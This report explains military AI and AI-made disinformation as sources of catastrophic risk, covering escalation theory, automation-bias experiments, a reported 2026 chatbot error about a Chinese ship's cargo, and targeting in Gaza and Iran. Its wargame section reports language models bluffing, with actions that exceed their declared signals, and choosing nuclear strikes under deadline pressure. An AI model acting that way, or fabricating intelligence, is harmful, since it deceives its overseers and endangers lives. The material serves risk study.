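# Military AI and disinformation as sources of catastrophic risk

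## What counts as a catastrophe and how wars escalate

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps armed forces sift intelligence, choose targets, plan operations or steer weapons. Closely related software generates text, images, audio and video, and has made convincing falsehoods easy to produce. Both uses appear on lists of catastrophic risks. People fear that military AI could turn a crisis between armed states into a very large war. AI-made falsehoods could do the same, or badly damage a society without any war.

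Concern about military computing is older than today's AI. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace it to the late Cold War, when Alan Borning called for scrutiny of the computers in nuclear command systems and the Soviet scholar Boris Raushenbakh warned against the total computerisation of any battle system. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list a military AI arms race and mass persuasion by AI alongside engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape control. Garcia (2026), in the Global Challenges Foundation report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that AI advice to commanders makes miscalculation between adversaries more likely, and ranks AI's entry into nuclear command as the most serious long-term danger.

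In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, at 85 seconds to midnight (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The Bulletin's scientists were concerned about both the unregulated use of AI in military systems and its role in spreading disinformation, according to Interaksyon's *Atomic scientists set ‘Doomsday Clock’ closer to midnight than ever*. The Clock records the judgement of a board of experts, so it is good evidence that informed people are worried but not of how likely the harm is.

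### Catastrophes and contributors to them

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale. The threshold for serious harm is a matter of convention. An early definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković treats 10,000 deaths as too few and 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, as enough. Maas and colleagues set the minimum at one million deaths, spread over several regions of the world and caused by a single event or a chain of linked events lasting from minutes to a few years. They concede that any threshold is contestable, but they need one because many scenarios with new weapons end in hundreds of thousands of deaths rather than hundreds of millions.

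If a catastrophe must cause at least a million deaths, disinformation qualifies only through the wars, famines or state collapses it helps cause. A country where nobody believes election results any longer has suffered serious harm, but that harm may involve far fewer than a million deaths.

Maas and colleagues also separate AI uses that would themselves be catastrophic from uses that raise the chance of a catastrophe whose destructive force comes from elsewhere. Their test case for a direct catastrophe is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. They take up a calculation by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, which assumes that a small armed drone costs 100 dollars, that half of the drones succeed, and that delivery doubles the total cost. An attack with 100,000 casualties would then need 200,000 drones and cost 40 million dollars.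 For comparison, a single American B61 nuclear bomb costs an estimated 4.9 million dollars, excluding the aircraft that carries it.

By the same arithmetic, killing a million people would take two million drones and cost 400 million dollars, which many states could afford. Maas and colleagues still conclude that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe on their own in the near term, because so many drones would be hard to produce and deliver, and because the states able to build such a fleet already own weapons that are at least as destructive. The arguments about delivery and existing weapons still hold, but the one about production is outdated. It relies on a 2019 forecast that about 2,000 attack drones would be bought worldwide over a decade, and the war in Ukraine has since turned small attack drones into a mass-produced munition.

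A large nuclear war would easily count as a catastrophe. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Even a regional nuclear war could qualify if smoke from burning cities cooled the climate. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that such a war would cut American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20 to 40% over the first five years and put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the models behind such figures.

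AI matters mainly as a contributor to catastrophe, and its contribution can be indirect. Maas and colleagues describe six routes: AI that makes nuclear launch decisions, AI that shortens the time humans have to make them, AI in supporting systems such as power grids, AI that distorts the information leaders rely on, AI-assisted cyberattacks on nuclear command, and military AI elsewhere that upsets the balance between nuclear rivals. Some of these routes don't require a working system, because a government may rush into a bad decision if it merely believes that its rival's AI can do something dangerous.

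### How conflicts escalate

Wars often grow beyond what the people who began them expected. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the American research institute RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds exist in people's minds, so more violence is not always escalation. During the Second World War, American submarines sank more and more Japanese merchant ships until they had wrecked Japan's economy, but no single step changed the terms of the conflict. The bombing of Hiroshima did change them in the eyes of both governments, although the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier had killed more people.

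The monograph distinguishes three mechanisms:

- **Deliberate escalation** is a step that a state takes knowing that it raises the stakes. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break the stalemate, and brought the United States in against it.
- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from a deliberate act whose effect on the other side the actor did not foresee. In 1995 NATO planners in Bosnia chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because they suited the job, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took the missiles' first use in that conflict for a major step up.
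- **Accidental escalation** follows from a mistaken or unauthorised act, as when an aircrew bombs the wrong target or strays across a border.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A threat of punishment may hold back an enemy who is weighing costs and benefits, but not one who does not know that a threshold exists. For the second case, the RAND monograph recommends finding out where the other side's thresholds lie and stating one's own. Even the best intelligence may not reveal a threshold, because a government may not know how it would react to an attack until one happens. According to the monograph, American analysts could not say with certainty, after decades of study, how Washington would respond to the destruction of American satellites. Accidents call for training, discipline and clear rules of engagement.

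A nuclear launch ordered because a computer wrongly reported an attack fits the scheme badly, since the order is deliberate but based on false information. Maas and colleagues, following a typology by James Johnson, classify this as inadvertent escalation. In a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer use "inadvertent" for acts that unknowingly cross a rival's threshold and "accidental" for mistaken or unauthorised ones, so a launch on a false alarm would be accidental. The SIPRI usage matches RAND's and is more common.

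Johnson's typology also includes catalytic escalation, which the RAND scheme lacks. Here a third party sets two others against each other, for instance by breaking into one side's nuclear command network and hoping the victim will blame its rival. Disinformation is an obvious tool for this.

### The nuclear vocabulary

A state has a **second-strike capability** if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Britain relies on submarines alone for this. As long as one is at sea and no enemy can find it, an attacker who destroyed every base on land would still face retaliation.

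**Strategic stability** is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. Two rivals with well-hidden submarines are stable however hostile they are, because neither could attack without being hit in return. A state with a few missiles in known places could lose them in a first strike. *Dangerous Thresholds* observes that new nuclear powers lack forces that would survive an attack, so they feel pressure to "use or lose" them when they feel threatened. Counterforce weapons, which target an opponent's military forces and above all its nuclear forces, can create the same pressure in an older nuclear power.

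**Launch on warning** is a posture that allows nuclear retaliation while the incoming missiles are still in flight. A president who adopts it may have to decide within minutes, based on satellite and radar data. The posture protects a force that would not survive on the ground, but it makes the decision depend on sensors that can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes the best-known failure of this kind, from 1983, when the Soviet satellite system Oko falsely reported an attack and the officer Stanislav Petrov chose to disregard it.

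**Nuclear command, control and communications**, or NC3, is the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and direct its nuclear forces. Soviet NC3 included both Oko and Petrov.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems are intertwined with the rest of a military. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks. An adversary might disable one with a cyberattack only to win a conventional battle, and the United States might respond as if the attack were preparation for a strike on its nuclear forces. That would be inadvertent escalation towards nuclear war, and it could happen even if neither side used AI in its nuclear weapons systems.

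### False information

**Disinformation** is false or misleading information spread with intent to deceive. Without that intent, it is **misinformation**. A forged photograph is disinformation when its maker posts it and misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but much less for how the information affects a reader.

**Synthetic media** are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. Many, such as obvious cartoons, deceive nobody. A **deepfake** is synthetic media that passes for a recording of a real person or event, such as a video in which a president appears to announce an attack. An **influence operation** is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. It may use true material as well as false.

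False information could cause large-scale harm in three ways. It can mislead leaders. For example, a head of government might act on a fabricated report of troop movements during a crisis. It can anger people into attacking one another or demanding retaliation that their leaders would have preferred to avoid. It can also slowly weaken institutions by eroding the trust that courts, elections and public health agencies need to work.

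The routes operate at very different speeds. A leader may have to judge a false report within minutes, before anyone can check it, whereas a correction that takes two days may still calm a crowd. Trust may take years to erode, and other causes such as economic decline would act over the same period, so the contribution of disinformation is hard to isolate. Maas and colleagues link the slow route to the fast ones, arguing that a society that cannot agree on what is true will find it harder to coordinate a way out of a nuclear crisis.

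### A simple model of the yearly risk

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep these mechanisms apart. For catastrophic war it runs:

yearly risk = crises per year × chance that a crisis escalates × chance that escalation becomes catastrophic

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the model behaves. Suppose a serious crisis between nuclear-armed states occurs once every five years (0.2 a year), one crisis in fifty escalates (0.02), and one escalation in four ends in catastrophe (0.25). Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 0.001, or 0.1%. If that risk stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. If AI doubles the chance that a crisis escalates and changes nothing else, the yearly risk rises to 0.2% and the 50-year risk to about 9.5%.

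Because the three factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the yearly risk, and raising all three by 26% has about the same effect (1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 ≈ 2). Several small effects that attract little notice can therefore add as much risk as one dramatic failure. Lowering a factor reduces the risk in the same proportion, so an AI system that helped an officer recognise a false alarm would reduce the risk by making escalation less likely.

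| Mechanism | Factor it mainly raises | How |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken AI output that automation bias (undue trust in a machine's answer) lets through | Chance that a crisis escalates | Commanders respond to a threat that is not there |
| Language models that give advice in a crisis | Chance that a crisis escalates | The advice may favour force over delay |
| Autonomous weapons and cyber agents | Crises per year; chance that a crisis escalates | Incidents begin without an order and outrun attempts to stop them |
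| AI that threatens a second-strike capability | Chance that a crisis escalates; chance that escalation becomes catastrophic | The threatened side has a reason to use its nuclear weapons early |
| False information that misleads leaders | Chance that a crisis escalates | Leaders act on events that did not happen |
| False information that inflames publics | Crises per year; chance that a crisis escalates | Unrest starts disputes, and anger makes concessions costly |
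| Slow weakening of institutions | All three, gradually | Governments lose the means to prevent, settle or contain a conflict |

Nobody can estimate the real values with confidence. Maas and colleagues report that analysts who try combine the record of past close calls with expert opinion, and that the results remain extremely uncertain because an all-out nuclear war has never occurred. There is even less evidence for AI. The Federation of American Scientists finds few if any cases of AI-supported decisions in nuclear or near-nuclear settings that anyone could use to check a system's performance.

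The values also depend on what counts as a crisis. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) counts military operations in three theatres "under the shadow of nuclear weapons" in 2025. With 3 crises a year instead of 0.2, the chance that each one escalates must fall from 2% to about 0.13% to give the same yearly risk.

The Federation divides the risk differently, as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which suits cases where an attacker exploits a weakness. The crisis model follows events in the order they would happen, so it shows when an intervention could still help. The crisis model fits the slow weakening of institutions least well, because a society can break down without an international crisis.

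## How mistaken AI output can reach military decisions

A decision-support system is software that describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions to a human decision-maker. Because it doesn't fire weapons itself, it can contribute to a war only by misleading someone who can issue orders.

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project to classify objects in drone video. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about it, told the Carnegie Endowment that a colonel on the team then pushed for a single digital map of the battlefield with AI built in. In an NPR interview reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, she compares the display to Google Earth and mentions more than 160 intelligence feeds. Image-recognition software labels what cameras and satellites pick up, other programs combine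 those labels with further data, and an officer sees the result on the map. PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* reports that newer systems use large language models, the software behind chatbots, to combine satellite images, social media feeds and intercepted communications. The officer sees the original image or intercept only by looking it up.

Descriptive AI systems identify or summarise what is in their data. An image classifier may label a vehicle as a rocket launcher, and a chatbot may summarise fifty intercepted messages. A classifier that performs well on images like its training data can fail when snow falls or the enemy repaints its trucks. Chatbots sometimes invent claims that sound right but have no basis in the data. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, observe that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious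 failures.

Predictive systems can estimate where a tank column will be tomorrow much more easily than they can estimate why it is moving, because an exercise and an invasion can look the same until the column reaches the border. Wars between major powers are also too rare to give these systems many examples to learn from.

Prescriptive systems recommend actions, such as which target to strike first. Opacity matters most in these systems, because a commander given a ranked list may be unable to find out which report put a target at the top. A language model's advice may also be biased towards force or restraint. An otherwise sensible recommendation can still be wrong if it is based on a false description of the situation.

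### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September 2026 (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*), and other outlets retold it in detail.

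US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

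According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept and board the vessel. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and halted the operation. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that more experienced analysts caught the mistake.

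| Stage | Possible safeguard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest and the intercepts | Failed: the false identification went forward |
| AI formats the report | A clear label shows that a chatbot produced the finding | Failed or absent: the report looked like any other |
| The report circulates | A common standard governs the checking of AI-assisted intelligence | Absent |
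| Commanders plan the boarding | They question the evidence before they commit forces | Failed: aircraft took off |
| The boarding is about to begin | Officials re-examine the intelligence | Worked |

Putting the chatbot's claim into the usual report format may have done as much harm as the original error. A chat transcript would have shown readers where the claim came from, but the formatted report suggested that an analyst had weighed the evidence. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that officials told CNN the government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

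Outlook India and The Maritime Executive both describe the officials' final, closer examination, but neither explains what prompted it. The reason matters because a mandatory review would probably catch the next error of this kind, while one person's hunch might not.

The whole account rests on unnamed sources. According to Israel National News, four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were airborne. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. Hindustan Times adds "if true" when it discusses the episode's implications.

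One source said that the report "almost started a war", though China might have answered a boarding with only a protest. Even so, the boarding would have created a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states over cargo that did not exist. Errors like this can therefore cause new crises as well as make existing ones more likely to escalate.

### Automation bias

The analyst's mistake looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The commanders' mistake was probably different, because they trusted a familiar kind of document without knowing that a machine had produced the finding in it.

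Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice from a system (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having good evidence that it is reliable.

An older military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two separate accidents and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to faults in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. The crews were following habits their organisation had taught them, so individual gullibility was at most part of the problem.

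Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people defer to such advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed rounds in which some features were hidden. In most rounds they then got a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

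People with the least AI background, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience, had a 20% predicted chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But the percentages count switches towards both right and wrong advice, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

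Kahn and colleagues directly measured how often people switched to follow wrong AI advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer, cadets made such switches in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

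This is encouraging evidence that some military groups resist bad advice better than civilians do, but, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that training is the reason. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did and after ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI errors.

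Several sources told CNN that younger analysts trust AI tools too readily, according to Outlook India. The West Point study can't show whether this is true, because it compares young cadets with young civilians and includes no older officers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These rates are hard to interpret. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in four rounds out of nine, so there should be about 524 AI-advised trials. The paper reports nearly that many, 516, so the sample appears to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the correct advice. If so, many of these "rejections" were people keeping a right answer.

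The experiment may also understate the danger of a reliable tool. The tool's advice was wrong half the time, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has used a tool for months without seeing it fail has more reason to stop checking its advice than a cadet using it for the first time.

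Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. That is sensible if the description is true, but a false description will mislead people who have learned to look for signs of reliability, much as a standard report misled the commanders in the case of the Chinese ship.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

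Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a navy screens 10,000 ships, of which 2 carry illicit cargo. If its system has a 95% chance of detecting each of those 2 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms and at most 2 correct ones.

- True alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- False alarms: 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are true: 1.9 ÷ 101.9 ≈ 2%

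An officer who is told that the system is "95% accurate" may assume that a flagged ship is almost certainly guilty, when the real chance is about one in fifty. For half of the alarms to be correct, the system would have to flag fewer than about one in 5,000 innocent ships.

An independent second check helps a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first, it will pass about 1.8 of the true alarms and one of the false ones, so nearly two-thirds of the remaining alarms will be true. Asking the same chatbot again adds much less, because it may repeat its mistake, and asking it to format the report adds nothing. Two systems that draw on the same false data are not independent either, whether the data are out of date or an adversary planted them.

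The calculation also depends on why someone examined the ship. If earlier evidence had given it a 10% chance of carrying illicit cargo, a flag from the same system would raise that chance to about 91%. An alarm from a routine sweep therefore deserves far more suspicion than one that confirms a well-founded tip, and a report should make clear which kind it is.

### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to review a target suggested by Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, citing a 2024 investigation by the *Washington Post*. They argue that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept.

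The main source of error may be the commander rather than the operator. A commander who accepts a lower confidence score gets more targets, including more false ones. An operator who diligently follows the rules will approve many of the false ones, so training operators to be sceptical would not fix the problem. Kahn and colleagues note that instructions to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even when no individual shows automation bias.

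In the 2026 war against Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Software generated hundreds of the target coordinates, according to a *Washington Post* account cited by Air Force Times. The strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds, although teams work in parallel and planners had presumably prepared some of the strikes before the war.

An American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, puts the death toll at more than 150, and the news aggregator Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* puts it at about 175 to 180, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which did not show that the building was a school.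 Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame humans, not AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets and that humans approved the strikes.

The evidence so far points to a bad database entry that would have been just as wrong without AI. AI may still have contributed, because faster targeting leaves less time to notice old data. It was still unclear whether anyone had verified this target when Air Force Times reported on the inquiries. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a missed note that identified the building as a school, so the correct information may have been available. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *LA Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He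 also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work.

### How far the tools have spread

American forces use AI tools at two levels. At one level, the people who find and strike targets use Maven. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Central Command reportedly relied on it heavily in the war against Iran, where it delivered information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Ukraine has comparable systems, including Delta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and make recommendations.

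GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, has spread much more widely. More than 1.3 million personnel used it within five months, according to TechRadar. That is over 40% of the three million military and civilian staff whom Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to equip with leading AI models under his January 2026 strategy. The user count does not measure how much personnel rely on the platform, since someone who used it once for an email counts the same as an analyst who uses it all day.

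The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes GenAI.mil's advertised uses, which include deep research and formatting documents. The analyst in the Chinese ship episode used AI for those two tasks, although nobody has established that the tool was GenAI.mil. The distinction between military and commercial software may not matter much here, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the Pentagon has also widened its choice of suppliers in 2026, with a reported agreement to use SpaceXAI's Grok and a partnership with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

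Because of this spread, an error can start at any of a million desks when an analyst queries a chatbot and turns the answer into a formal report. Supervising all of those desks is harder than supervising a targeting cell, which is a single unit even if it has a staff of 2,000.

### People misidentify targets too

Defenders of these systems reply that human judgement is a poor standard of safety. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information. Everyone on board would have survived if the crew had trusted the system.

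In December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 during a Houthi attack after people on board mistook it for an anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The strike group's legal officer was the first on its staff to notice friendly markings on the supposed missile. The officer in charge of the watch then took almost five minutes to intervene, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports. People made serious mistakes, but a cruiser's crew relies largely on its combat system to see what is in the air, so it is hard to separate human error from machine error.

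The cause of a 2026 friendly-fire incident in Kuwait is similarly uncertain. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* points to a Patriot missile, while anonymous sources in the *Wall Street Journal* blame a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

Software could plausibly prevent some of these errors. A tool that compared every planned target with recent maps and school records might have raised an alarm over Minab. It would not need to choose targets, and its false alarms would waste time rather than kill people. The case for such tools is strongest where current records exist and a person can check the alert quickly.

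An AI tool can lower the error rate and still increase the number of errors. Suppose people misidentify 2 of every 100 targets and a tool halves that rate. If the tool also lets a force strike 1,000 targets instead of 100, the number of mistakes rises from 2 to 10. Defenders of such tools can answer that many of the extra strikes would have happened anyway, only later in the war and with worse information.

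Whether mistakes are caught depends largely on how armed forces use the time and staff that AI frees. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, a command could assign a few dozen of the others to check the results against independent sources. For now, analysts seem to be under pressure to work faster instead. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI has raised expectations of how quickly analysts should produce and share reports, according to The Indian Express.

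## How language models behave in simulated crises

A decision-support system can describe a crisis correctly and still recommend a bad response. Crises between nuclear-armed states are too rare to show how often language models would do this, so researchers place the models in simulated crises and record which actions from a list their outputs name.

### How a language-model wargame works

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early design for these simulations in 2024, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes and reuses it. Eight copies of one language model each play a country with its own history and aims. Each simulated day, a program sends every copy a long prompt describing the world from its country's point of view, and the copy replies with actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack.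 A language model then summarises the effects of these actions, and the summary goes into the next day's prompts. A game lasts 14 days.

Each country gets an escalation score based on its actions. The researchers assigned each action a fixed number of points, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. It therefore takes 30 peace offers to cancel one nuclear attack, and one day of severe escalation in a single game can raise an average score considerably.

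Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. Escalation rose early in all three situations, no model reduced it during a game, and the jumps were unpredictable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the arms races in these games rarely ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. This suggests that RLHF restrains escalation, although one model is weak evidence.

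In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. Most of this research lacks such a human comparison. Later papers differ on how aggressive the models were. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that they were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that they could be more aggressive, and add that the game had no nuclear options. According to both papers, the models' answers changed with the details of the scenario.

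### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. The invented states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army.

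In each turn, a model goes through three steps:

1. It assesses the situation, including how far the opponent's past actions matched its announcements.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It issues a signal, which is a declared intention, and picks an action, which may differ from the signal.

Both sides decide at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal or action until the turn is over. Because signals and actions are separate, Payne can measure bluffing. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, its actions went beyond its signals 70% of the time.

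The menu has 30 options. Eight are concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The last ten are nuclear, ranging from an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gives every option a number for scoring, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for full strategic war, but the models receive only the descriptions.

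The simulation also includes accidents. When a model picks a nuclear-level action, the program has a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learns that it was unintended. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use (450) or higher | Reached strategic nuclear threat (850) or higher | Reached full strategic war (1,000) |
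|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model's percentages are out of 14, because a game the model plays against itself counts twice. Gemini's 7% is therefore one game, and GPT-5.2's 14% is two.

Only Gemini deliberately chose full strategic war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game. It had been told in the scenario text that the opponent might launch within hours and that the side striking first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 never chose full strategic war, but the accident mechanic escalated its choices to that level in two games. In one it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below full strategic war, and in the other a campaign of tactical strikes, three steps below.

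No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices). Payne concludes that the models never accommodated an opponent or withdrew. That is slightly too strong, since a side that has advanced gives up ground when it returns to its starting positions.

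Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. After an action at the nuclear level, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time. For actions at the level of tactical use or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

### The 95% figure

Press coverage of Payne's study focused on the figure of 95%. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that the models "launched nuclear strikes" in 95% of scenarios. Payne's paper uses the figure in one passage for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which can be just announcements, and in another for the share of games with tactical nuclear use.

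The 95% figure for nuclear use must include every game in which either side crossed the threshold, because no single model crossed it in more than 86% of its games. That amounts to 20 of the 21 games. The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

"Launched nuclear strikes" is still too strong. Payne counts every action from 450 upwards as tactical nuclear use, but two of the options above 450 are worded as threats. One is to target major cities and demand surrender, and the other is to prepare a strategic strike as a last warning. A model that went straight to either would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before any model had crossed the nuclear threshold, so the share of games with an actual nuclear attack may be somewhat below 95%. Computer Weekly also misattributes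 Gemini's 79% rate of tactical strikes to GPT-5.2.

### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side with more territory would win. Half of these games ended well before the deadline because one side had gained enough territory to win outright. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of cases. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached that level in all of them. Its median peak on Payne's scale rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening cities and issuing a final warning).

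One of these games was a contest over mineral deposits in which the side ahead on turn 15, the last turn, would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, and its written reasoning included the line "there is no future turn to recover". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2's government faced overthrow, and the model held back for 18 turns. Gemini then predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort, but it chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full strategic war.

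Payne suggests that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that only strong pressure can overcome, rather than a prohibition. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

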